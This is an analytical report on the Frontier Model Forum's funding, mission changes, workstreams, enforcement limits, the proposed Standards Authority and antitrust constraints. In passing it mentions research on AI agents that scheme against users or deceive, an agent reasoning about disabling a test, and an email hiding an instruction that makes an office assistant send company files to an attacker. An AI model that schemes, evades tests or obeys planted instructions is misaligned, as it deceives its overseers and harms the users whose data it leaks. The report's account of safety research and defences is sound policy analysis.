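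This is an inference, and the fees could be unequal. If Google and Microsoft had paid $700,000 each in the first year, and Anthropic and OpenAI $300,000 each, the average would still be $500,000. Many trade associations charge their larger members more. Each Forum member has one director, which would be consistent with equal fees but doesn't prove them.

The timing of the payments could also make the calculation wrong. Amazon and Meta joined six weeks before the end of FY2024. At a rate of $500,000 a year, dues for those weeks would have added about $57,000 per company and pushed the year's total above $2.1 million. The total was exactly $2.0 million, so the Forum probably started charging the two companies in July.

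However, the two newcomers might have owed the missing $500,000 between them, as joining fees of $250,000 each. The founders would then have paid only $375,000 each in the first year, and the average would have to have risen to exactly $500,000 the next year for some other reason. The $3.0 million may also be rounded, or include a little income from other sources. Equal fees of $500,000 are still the simplest explanation.

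### What is $500,000 to a member?

TechCentral.ie put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at roughly $13 billion, or about $500,000 every 20 minutes. The company spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year, or about $2.2 million an hour, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI revenue surges to 13 bln but losses continue to mount*. The Forum's entire income for FY2025 would have paid for less than an hour and a half of that spending.

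Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all have far higher revenues than OpenAI did in 2025. Equal fees therefore take a larger share of revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic, though not enough to matter. Any of the six members could easily pay ten times as much, so the budget is limited only by what they choose to contribute.

The Forum's budget may be reasonable, because the Forum doesn't train models or run laboratories, and writing briefs and organising meetings is cheap. Its members also contribute their specialists' time, which does not count as revenue on a Form 990. A company that sends two biologists and a security engineer to working groups might spend as much on their time as the Forum spends on some of the smaller items in its accounts. The budget therefore understates what members contribute, though nobody has published an estimate of the difference.

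But $3 million would not pay for much independent testing. The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity *RFP* (2024) offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. One member's annual fee would cover one such project. If the Forum wanted to test every major model itself, rather than just recommend how companies should do it, it would need a much larger budget.

### The AI Safety Fund's money

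The AI Safety Fund has about $12 million in total funding, four times the Forum's income for FY2025. Its donors were the four founding companies, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three philanthropic organisations: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The Forum announced more than $10 million when it launched the fund in October 2023 but did not say how much each donor gave, so it is unclear whether the companies provided most of the money.

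The fund's $12 million was not part of the Forum's budget. The Meridian Institute, which then ran the fund, handled the money separately from the members' dues and the Forum's spending on programmes in FY2024. The Forum reported no contributions and no grants in its first tax return, although the fund had started awarding grants by April 2024.

Keeping the money at Meridian also put some distance between the companies and the researchers. The Frontier Model Forum called Meridian the fund's "independent administrator" in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024. The 2024 call for proposals promised that the fund was independent of its funders and that applicants who criticized the funders could still receive money. This matters because some grantees test the funders' products, and a researcher who expects to need another grant may hesitate to publish an embarrassing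 result.

Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over running the AI Safety Fund. In November the Forum awarded the second round of grants, giving more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients chosen from more than 100 proposals. That was far more than the Forum had received in dues in all of FY2025. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects such as Apollo Research's work on monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users. Meridian had set the January 2025 deadline for the biosecurity proposals, and the Forum has not said how much of the selection was complete when it took over.

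The Forum now directly controls money that a separate organisation used to manage. The donors gave the money for safety research, which limits how the Forum can spend it. But the Forum's directors work for the AI companies, and it now runs a fund that pays people to find faults in those companies' models. On its *AI Safety Fund* page, the Forum still promises support for "independent research", but it no longer describes the fund as independent of its funders and does not mention an outside committee to approve grants.

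The first round came to $4 million, so the two rounds leave less than $2.8 million of the $12 million to distribute, before subtracting Meridian's costs and any other grants. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research.

The Forum also funds some research outside these two rounds. *Latest from the FMF*, from June 2025, announced a large laboratory study that the Forum was funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The researchers would give one group of novices an AI model and another only the internet, then compare how well the groups carried out a biological procedure. The Forum did not say what the study cost or whether its share came from dues or the AI Safety Fund.

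The Forum's next tax returns will be more interesting than its first because it now also manages money from philanthropists. An audit would also be more useful now than when the Forum went without one, since it then had $2 million of its members' money and paid no grants.

### Does it matter that only the members pay?

The Frontier Model Forum advises on how AI companies should behave, and the only income listed on its website is fees from its members, which are AI companies.

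Equal fees make the Forum somewhat less dependent on any one company. If Google paid half the budget, the staff would have reason to worry about Google's opinion in particular. Instead, each of the six companies provides a sixth of the income, down from a quarter before Amazon and Meta joined. If one left, the other five could replace its fee by paying $100,000 more each. The Forum also had enough cash in June 2024 to cover nearly five months of spending at that year's rate.

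This protection works against one company, but not against all six. Suppose the staff wanted to recommend that outside experts get three months to test every new model before release. The delay would cost all the members sales, and if they objected, the Forum would have no other income to rely on. The members wouldn't have to threaten to withhold their fees, because the staff know those fees pay their salaries.

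However, the companies could stop such a recommendation without using money, because they appoint the directors, who could reject it. Outside money alone would therefore not make the Forum independent, since the same directors would decide how to spend it.

Some philanthropists also have ties to the AI industry. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, used to run Google. Donors cannot claim the charitable tax deduction for gifts to a trade association, which makes the Forum less attractive to them. Government funding would avoid these problems, but the Forum advises governments and might become reluctant to criticise an agency that funded it.

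Dues give each company influence beyond its board seat, because a member that loses a vote can leave once its commitment ends and stop paying. But the money would probably be the smaller loss, since the Forum depends on its members more for information and expertise than for cash, and a larger budget would not change that. If OpenAI left, the other members could easily cover the $500,000, but they could not replace what its engineers know about attacks on OpenAI's models.

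## How has its stated mission changed?

The Forum set out in 2023 to make frontier AI safe, responsible and useful. It now describes its mission as "advancing frontier AI safety and security", and its main concerns are weapons and cyberattacks. Its work had already narrowed by August 2024, when it was concentrating on biology and cybersecurity but still described its mission as "safety" alone.

### How the wording changed

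| Date and place | Purpose | Research | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, launch text | "Safe and responsible development" | Safety research that enables "independent, standardized evaluations" | "A wide range of potential risks" |
| September 2024, website | "Safe development and deployment" | "Independent research and science" of AI safety | Risks to "public safety and critical infrastructure" |
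| December 2025, annual report | "Safety and security" | "The science" of AI safety and security | Risks to "public safety and security", including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats |
| September 2026, about page | Same as December 2025 | Same | Same |
| November 2026, home page | "Safety and security" | "Science and independent research" | Risks to "public safety and national security" |

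The biggest loss was the founders' fourth objective, to support applications of AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. By September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum no longer offered to work on these applications and mentioned such benefits only as a reason to make the most advanced models safe, "so that they can meet society's most pressing needs". The founders had also listed "combating cyber threats" among the useful applications. Cyberattacks now appear in the mission as a danger, although the Forum has also published a brief on using AI for defence.

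The Forum also dropped the word "responsible" from its mission. In 2024 it wanted AI systems to be "safe and responsible", and by December 2025 "safe, secure, and beneficial". Technology companies often use "responsible AI" to describe work on fairness, privacy and transparency, so the change fits an organisation that does little on those subjects.

The Frontier Model Forum's about page no longer describes research as "independent", though its home page still does. It is hard to tell whether this change means anything. An editor may have cut the word because the older phrase, "independent research and science of frontier AI safety", was clumsy. The Forum also published a report on third-party assessments in August 2025, which suggests it is still interested in outside scrutiny. But the word disappeared sometime between September 2024 and December 2025, a period in which the Forum also took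 over the AI Safety Fund from an independent administrator.

The Frontier Model Forum's home page is probably out of date. In November 2026 it still featured a technical report from April 2025 and listed only the four founders. The phrase "national security" may therefore be older wording rather than the latest step in a steady move towards defence. The Forum used the phrase in March and June 2025, but Meserole spoke of "public safety and security" when he testified to Congress a year later.

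"Security" has two meanings, and the Forum works on both. In computing, it means protecting a system from attackers, for example by stopping thieves from copying a model's weights. Governments also use it to mean protecting a country from its enemies, who might use a model to plan an attack. AI researchers usually use "safety" more broadly, to also cover accidents and models that pursue goals nobody intended.

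Much of the Frontier Model Forum's mission has stayed the same. Its three current mandates correspond to the founders' three priorities for the first year: best practices, research and information-sharing. Its membership requirements on "societal risks" were also the same in June 2025 as in September 2024.

In the annual report, Meserole wrote that the Frontier Model Forum had pursued "a singular mission" of safety and security since its founding. This fairly describes the three mandates but is less accurate about the wording. In August 2024 the Forum had described its core mission as advancing "frontier AI safety", and the founders had also promised to help with cancer and the climate.

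### Did the work change as well?

The Forum's workstreams changed less than its mission statement:

| August 2024 | June 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI and Bio | AI-Bio | AI-Bio |
| Frontier AI and Cyber | AI-Cyber | AI-Cyber |
| Frontier AI Security | AI Security | AI Security |
| Frontier AI Safety Frameworks | Safety Frameworks | Frontier Frameworks |
| Frontier AI Safety Evaluations | – | – |
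| – | – | AI-Nuclear |

Three of the five original workstreams already dealt with biology, cyberattacks and the protection of models. The Frontier Model Forum explained in its *Progress Update* of August 2024 that it had chosen these subjects for their importance to public safety. It had set up standing groups of specialists from member firms on biology and cyber threats, and had begun to bring together the firms' security experts. The Forum later removed evaluations from its menu of workstreams, but it now lists the evaluation briefs under frameworks, so it probably merged the two workstreams.

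The most visible change of name was in the Frontier Model Forum's website menu, where "Safety Frameworks" in June 2025 had become "Frontier Frameworks" by March 2026. The Forum had already begun to use both terms. The cover of its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), dated 18 June, has the series title "Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks" beside a description of "frontier AI safety frameworks". In the annual report, the Forum went further and removed "Safety" from the titles of two briefs it had already published, though its list of publications still has the original titles.

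The contents of the frameworks did not change with the name. The opening paragraph of the Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page refers to "risk management frameworks", where the annual report had "safety frameworks". Further down, the page still uses the old term and describes the same work on thresholds, tests and safeguards. There was also a practical argument for a neutral name, because only two of the six members, Amazon and Google, had "safety" in the names of their own frameworks.

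The Frontier Model Forum's AI-Nuclear Workstream was a more substantial addition. It deals with threats such as someone using AI to target a facility that processes radioactive material. The Forum prepared for this work with VCDNP, a disarmament and non-proliferation centre in Vienna, which says the two organisations arranged consultations between AI and nuclear security experts in the second half of 2025. According to a report based on these consultations and two online meetings, most of the work of reducing the risks would fall to the nuclear security community, not the AI companies.

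Adding nuclear security was an unusual choice for an organisation focused on the gravest dangers, because the Forum thinks nuclear material is already better protected than other targets. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) states that physical barriers and mature security systems "substantially mitigate" the risks from AI to materials and facilities. A chatbot that can explain how a bomb works still cannot supply the enriched uranium. The Forum nonetheless considered the subject essential, and adding it filled a gap, since its mission names nuclear threats. By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published only this short update on the subject, partly because a detailed paper could help an attacker.

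The Frontier Model Forum's publications have also shifted toward biology and cybersecurity. Its first two briefs, on red-teaming and on measuring the computation used in training, were general. Since July 2024 it has published five briefs on biology and several on cybersecurity, but none whose title refers to discrimination, jobs, disinformation, climate or medicine. The word "safety" appears in the titles of six of the eight briefs from July 2024 to March 2025, but in none of the titles of the 11 briefs and technical reports from June 2025 to July 2026. The Forum used to call its tests "safety evaluations" and now often calls them "capability assessments".

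The Frontier Model Forum's broad mandate to share information has narrowed into a specific service. Its founders had wanted companies, governments and other interested parties to exchange information about "AI safety and risks". *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, describes a "narrowly scoped" agreement, open only to members and intended for key risks to national security and public safety. The Forum had spent the previous year defining the scope with its members' experts and lawyers. A company could use the agreement to warn its rivals about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a weapon, but could not expect to use it to discuss a chatbot that gave women worse career advice than men.

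The Forum now wants to include more organisations while covering the same subjects. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, it announced plans for a trial with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance on "dual-use prompts" in biology and cybersecurity, which both legitimate researchers and attackers might ask.

Meserole put even more emphasis on security in June 2026, when he testified to a subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee. He said the Forum dealt with large-scale risks, "including and especially" those from advanced cyber capabilities. He also described the AI Safety Fund's grants as money for "AI security research and evaluations". Six months earlier, in the annual report, he had described the fund's work as "novel safety evaluations" and other research. The fund's first grants covered biosafety tests,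 dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI, so "security" was a loose description. But the hearing was about cybersecurity, so any witness would have stressed the relevant part of their work.

### Why did the mission change?

The mission changed partly because the Forum was new. Its founders had borrowed their fourth objective from the White House commitments before the Forum had any staff. A small staff could not work on cancer, climate change and every risk from AI, so the Forum had to choose subjects on which its members had information to share.

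The members had most in common on catastrophic misuse. In its February 2026 report on cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum noted that every member's safety framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Rivals can cooperate on such threats without revealing much about their commercial plans. They would find it harder to agree on how many jobs their products should replace, or what a chatbot should say about an election. The narrow scope of the information-sharing agreement, which took a year of work with lawyers, also suggests that practical limits helped shape the mission.

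The models were also improving. In his testimony, Meserole traced their progress at finding "zero-days", software flaws unknown to the people responsible for fixing them. In summer 2024 an AI agent in a US military research competition found and repaired a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. In late spring 2025 researchers at Berkeley used the leading models to find 15 zero-days in open-source software, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that August. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a common test of hacking skill.

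This progress is a good reason for the Forum's many recent publications on cyberattacks. The Forum limited even its November 2026 scheme for rating jailbreaks to cyber threats. But growing capabilities do not explain why the Forum chose these subjects in 2024, before most of the progress Meserole described. He told Congress that the Forum had done its work "in anticipation" of the capabilities of 2026. Growing capabilities also do not explain why the frameworks no longer have "safety" in their name, since a dangerous model requires the same framework under either name.

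Politics better explains the vocabulary. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and his government was less receptive to talk of AI safety. In February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US government turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In September 2024 the Forum still described its mission in terms of safety. By 28 March 2025, when it announced the information-sharing agreement, Meserole was calling the mission "frontier AI safety and security". The Forum added "security" before the American institute changed its name, so it was not just copying that decision. Both organisations may have been responding to the same political change, which would fit the dates fairly well. The Forum renamed its frameworks workstream later, between June 2025 and the annual report that December.

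The Forum also depends on officials to read its work. In December 2024 it answered a request from the US AI Safety Institute about "safety considerations" for chemical and biological models. In March 2026 it answered one from CAISI about "security considerations" for AI agents. The government chose both phrases, and a trade association has little to gain by using a different word when an agency asks about security.

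Congress also had its own priorities for the June hearing, which was partly about strengthening America's technology base and maintaining its lead, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). Meserole's warning that foreign rivals were copying American models suited that audience, but the Forum had already published its brief on distillation in February.

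The Forum has not publicly explained why it changed its wording, so the political explanation rests mainly on timing. That explanation is also incomplete, because the Forum had a security workstream before the 2024 election, still puts "safety" first in its mission, and has kept the name of the AI Safety Fund. The Forum probably chose its subjects for practical reasons and then described them in words that a new government would welcome.

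### Does the Forum still work on loss of control?

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum took seriously the fear of loss of control, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. In the launch text, Microsoft's Brad Smith said that companies must ensure AI "remains under human control". The planned research included scalable oversight and "emergent behaviors", which are abilities or habits that no one designed into the model.

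The current mission mentions weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of control. It introduces them with "including", so the list is not meant to be complete, and the Forum covers loss of control elsewhere. Its June 2025 report on risks treated "advanced autonomous behavior" as one of three domains for safety frameworks, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The report's examples were AI systems that pursue goals conflicting with human intentions, and systems that improve themselves so quickly that governments cannot keep up.

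In the same report, the Forum described autonomy as entirely new and without established methods of assessment. It wrote that every member's framework included at least two of the three domains. Since all the frameworks cover cyberattacks, one could meet this description by adding only biological weapons and leaving out autonomy. That makes autonomy a weaker basis for joint work, though arguably a better subject for joint research.

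"Model autonomy" is also among the capabilities that members may discuss under the information-sharing agreement. In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers. But its examples were security vulnerabilities, jailbreak collections and improved safety protocols, so it is unclear whether any member had shared a finding about autonomy.

The January 2026 brief on chain-of-thought monitorability is closer to the founders' research plans. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If an agent writes that it intends to disable a test, a person or another program reading its reasoning may be able to stop it. The AI Safety Fund has also paid for research on deceptive AI and on monitors for scheming agents.

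However, autonomy has no workstream of its own. In his written testimony, Meserole discussed it mainly as a security problem. He warned that an agent is especially vulnerable if it can read private data, receive material from untrusted sources and send messages to the outside world. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in an email that causes an office assistant with all three abilities to send the company's files to the attacker. Limiting the assistant's access would help, and might also contain an agent that misbehaved without an attacker. But this advice does not cover how a developer could detect that its model has acquired a dangerous goal.

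### Is the narrower mission better?

The Forum gave its own reasons for concentrating on extreme risks in the June 2025 report. A risk belongs in a frontier AI framework, it argued, if four things are true:

1. The model makes the danger worse than it already is with existing tools, such as search engines.
2. The harm could be severe and widespread, for example tens of billions of dollars in damage.
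3. There is a credible way for it to happen, even if it is unlikely.
4. The harm could be immediate or impossible to reverse.

Most subjects the Forum leaves out fail at least one of these tests. A hiring program that rejects qualified women can do serious harm, but an employer can find the pattern in its records and correct it. AI could cost workers far more than tens of billions of dollars in wages, though probably over years, which gives governments some time to respond. Misinformation is a closer case. A fake recording released the night before an election could change the result before anyone exposed it, but forgers had other tools before AI, so people disagree about how much worse the models make the problem.

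The Forum also argued that governments generally recognise extreme risks from AI, while views of other harms may depend on culture. Few governments want a private group to have a biological weapon, but governments disagree about what counts as misinformation. A small organisation is therefore more likely to produce something widely useful if it writes about biological threats than about misinformation. Other organisations, including the Partnership on AI, already work on AI's wider social effects.

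However, those effects are already harming people, as Emily Bender objected on the day of the launch. The Forum has since moved further from the subjects she raised. Its four tests are designed to find catastrophes, so harms that build up slowly will tend not to meet them, even if they eventually affect more people. The Forum requires members to acknowledge societal risks but gives them almost no joint work on these risks. The AI Safety Fund is a partial exception, because its second round of grants included research on synthetic content, such as realistic fake images.

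The emphasis on misuse is also convenient for the companies. Most people will first blame a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon, but they will blame the developer if a model discriminates against job applicants or escapes human control. The Forum acknowledged in its 2025 report that AI frameworks focus more on misuse than aviation risk management does, which concentrates on unintentional failures. Its explanation was reasonable, since people are more likely to use an AI model than an airliner to build something dangerous, but AI models can fail unintentionally too.

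The Forum's decision to leave bias and employment to others is easier to defend than its limited attention to loss of control. Loss of control meets the Forum's own criteria for an extreme risk because it could be severe and irreversible, and a rare event can still be credible. Outside researchers can test a hiring program for bias by sending it invented applications, but they usually can't examine an unreleased model for signs of deception unless its developer gives them access. The Forum's members already have access to their own models.

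## What power does it have over its members?

No public document gives the Forum the power to audit, fine, suspend or expel a member. Nor does any describe the Forum rechecking whether members still meet the conditions for joining. The unpublished bylaws may let the directors remove a member, as the bylaws of many associations do. But expulsion would be a mild punishment, because a company can build and sell frontier models without belonging to the Forum. By contrast, federal law requires most American brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels generally loses its business.

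### Agreeing, publishing, requiring, enforcing

An industry body can go to different lengths to get its members to adopt a practice. Take a test of whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus:

| Step | What the body does | Does the Forum do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Experts from the member firms settle on a good test | Yes, in its working groups |
| Publish | It recommends the test to all developers | Yes, in its briefs and reports |
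| Require | It makes the test a condition of membership | Only in general terms: members must assess safety, but the Forum prescribes no test |
| Enforce | It checks who has run the test and penalises those who haven't | Not under any published rule |

The Forum's requirements are mainly its membership criteria, and it is unclear whether they still apply after a company joins. The Forum writes on its membership page that "member firms must" meet these criteria, which sounds like a continuing duty, but it introduces them as a description of the companies it seeks "to admit". The only duties that clearly continue are taking part in workshops and paying for at least three years.

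The information-sharing agreement is stricter. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a May brief from the Frontier Model Forum, lists nine purposes for which a company may use what it learns from the others, all related to safety or security. If OpenAI warned Microsoft about a jailbreak, Microsoft could use the warning to strengthen its own filters but not to win over OpenAI's customers. A company harmed by a breach of the agreement might be able to sue, depending on its terms. But sharing is voluntary, and the rules cover how members handle one another's information, not how they build or release models.

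Other bodies can make the Forum's recommendations binding. Meserole told Congress that the Forum contributes to standards efforts, and he cited a draft American standard for managing the risks of frontier AI. A customer could write such a standard into a contract, or a legislature could write it into law. Similarly, California's attorney general has been able since January 2026 to seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own published frontier AI framework. The Forum has no known power to punish a member for the same breach.

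### What if a member drops a safety promise?

The Forum requires only that a member's safety reviews be able to delay or suspend a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once went much further. From 2023, it committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In version 3 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause on its own.

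Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would find it harder to do useful safety research. It added that governments had been slow to act, that tests often could not show whether a model had become dangerous, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone if it stopped training models. The company instead promised regular public reports on its models' risks.

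Anthropic almost certainly still meets the Forum's condition, which covers releasing models, not training them. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April, two months after its policy change, suggests that its reviews can still hold a model back. The new policy is harder to reconcile with the 2024 Seoul commitments, which all six members signed and which cover development as well as release. The Forum has no published role in enforcing those commitments either.

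Suppose Anthropic had gone further and abolished its reviews, so that no test result could delay a release. It would then clearly fail the condition. Meserole or the other directors could ask for an explanation, but no published rule specifies who would investigate, how long Anthropic would have to fix the problem, or what would happen if it refused. If the other five companies could expel it and did, Anthropic would save its fee but lose access to their warnings. The other companies would also lose access to Anthropic's warnings, so they would have a good reason to keep it in.

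### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's members have been planning a body that might go further than the Forum. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, modelled on FINRA, that would test the most powerful systems before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for joint work on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

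A Chinese summary of that report, by Li Jia (李佳), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the Authority four proposed tasks:

1. To support tests by outside experts before a developer releases a model.
2. To write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
3. To spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made.
4. To set qualifications for independent auditors.

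The working group had not decided whether the Authority would also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group was considering well-known outsiders for the top posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. It had not yet approached everyone on the list.

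The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. Stan reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li reports that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government did any more.

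Losing federal backing made the comparison with FINRA much weaker. FINRA's penalties work because membership is compulsory, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. Without a similar law for AI, companies could agree by contract to accept fines, but the Authority would have no power over a developer that refused to sign. Stan notes that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to join the first round of evaluations, so the Authority might begin with power over only the companies that agreed to it.

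By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Authority had launched or settled its powers.

### Why not use the Forum?

No published account explains how the Authority would work with the Forum, or why the three companies did not give the Forum new powers instead, so their reasons can only be inferred. Li contrasts the two only briefly, describing the Authority as better able to carry out its decisions and take a direct part in testing.

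Meta is probably one of them. It has a seat on the Forum's board but rejects any review of models before release, a major part of the new plan. Three companies that already agree can draw up rules faster than six that disagree.

Money may be another reason to create a body outside the Forum. Hassabis wrote that funding for his proposed body "would need to be substantial", according to The Straits Times, because the body would have to attract leading experts and pay for large-scale testing. The members could increase the Forum's small budget, but if they were going to build a testing organisation almost from nothing, they had less reason to build it inside the Forum.

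The companies may also have wanted to protect the Forum's confidential exchange of warnings, since an engineer might hesitate to describe a weakness to an organisation that could fine her employer for it. This would be a good reason to keep the two bodies separate, but none of the three companies is known to have given it.

Microsoft's absence is harder to explain. It helped found the Forum and called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, so one might have expected it to support a stricter body.

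One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical of the idea. In Li's summary, this person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution, which does not necessarily solve the problem. The three companies have already created one institution for frontier safety, so they need to explain what the second could do that the first could not.

### The White House accord

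On 29 September, five days after the report about the Authority, six companies signed a set of commitments with President Trump. They overlap only partly with the Forum's members:

| Company | Forum member | Planning the Authority | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
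| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | No | No | Yes |

The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also agreed to outside audits and to have an independent committee of each company's board review reports on the controls. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing these commitments. Trump called them "morally binding", and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start".

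The accord's written terms still require more than the Forum's do. A Forum member must support third-party evaluations in some form, whereas a signatory must let outsiders audit it. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to meet a 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. The companies may therefore have to choose their auditors before the Authority exists to say who is qualified.

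Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord even though they had opposed the plan for a regulator. This suggests they objected less to audits than to a permanent body with power over their companies, though political pressure could also explain why they signed.

### What does antitrust law allow?

Antitrust law might stop the Forum from enforcing strict rules, even if all six members wanted it to. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the motive, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

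Warning a rival about a jailbreak is fairly safe, because each company can still decide how to respond. A promise by six rivals not to release any model until all of them had finished a safety test would be much riskier, because they would be agreeing to stop competing to release first, and customers would wait longer for better products.

A safety purpose may not protect the agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics barred members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The court replied, in effect, that only Congress could decide that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could argue that their case is different because a common safety test need not affect prices, but a joint pause would be harder to defend.

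Punishing a member carries some legal risk too. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative for office-supply shops had not automatically broken antitrust law by expelling a member. The ruling left more room for a claim against a group that controls something its competitors need. A developer expelled from the Forum might have such a claim if it could not protect its models without the Forum's warnings.

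Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from even clearly beneficial cooperation. The Forum's caution about discussing distillation is an example. On 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slower AI development. Executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything, so the subscribers will need to prove more than that. The suit did not name the Forum, but lawyers for its members now have another reason to be careful about what the companies discuss there.

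Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions make sense, but for different kinds of work. OpenAI can test its own models more thoroughly without anyone's permission, but without a waiver it would risk violating antitrust law if it agreed with Google that neither would release a new model before a certain date.

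A bill in Congress would address part of the problem. Policy Soup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026) describes its purpose as establishing how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. A member introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. Judging by its title, it would help the Forum exchange warnings but would not protect a joint decision to delay a release. An Authority without government oversight would face the same difficulty, probably to a greater degree, because it would be trying to do more.

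### Would the Forum be better with penalties?

The best argument against giving the Forum penalties is that its members would tell it less. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that the value of information-sharing "erodes quickly" if companies fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a loss to competitors. This matters most for near misses. Suppose Google finds in testing that one of its models almost gave useful help with a nerve agent, and repairs the safeguard before release. Nobody was harmed, and Google may have no legal duty to report it. Other developers would still benefit from checking their own models for the same flaw. If warning them could lead to a fine, Google's lawyers would probably advise against it.

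A body without penalties can also act faster because it does not need hearings, appeals or rules of evidence. Speed matters because a warning about a new jailbreak is most useful on the day someone finds the jailbreak.

However, the public cannot tell how well the sharing agreement works. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that how members implemented and used it was "unclear". The Forum has since reported that shared information led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it did not say how many warnings they had exchanged or describe any flaw they had fixed. Some secrecy is necessary, but a yearly count of warnings would not help an attacker. Membership is also voluntary, so the Forum has the least influence over a company that has stopped caring about safety, even though the public would most want someone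 to control such a company.

Other dangerous industries use separate organisations to encourage honest reporting and to enforce the rules. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish them, but it usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly, which gives pilots a reason to be honest.

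The nuclear industry has something like a stronger version of the Forum. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and grades them. It keeps the grades confidential, but chief executives see how their plants compare with their peers', and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. The Institute cannot close a plant. That power belongs to a government regulator.

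The Forum could borrow this idea without becoming a regulator. Once a year, each member could show an independent auditor the cases in which its safety review had delayed a release, or explain why there were none. The Forum could then publish whether each company still met its membership conditions. Each company would still make its own release decisions, so this should raise fewer antitrust problems than a joint pause. Members would also have a reason to keep their review processes working after joining.
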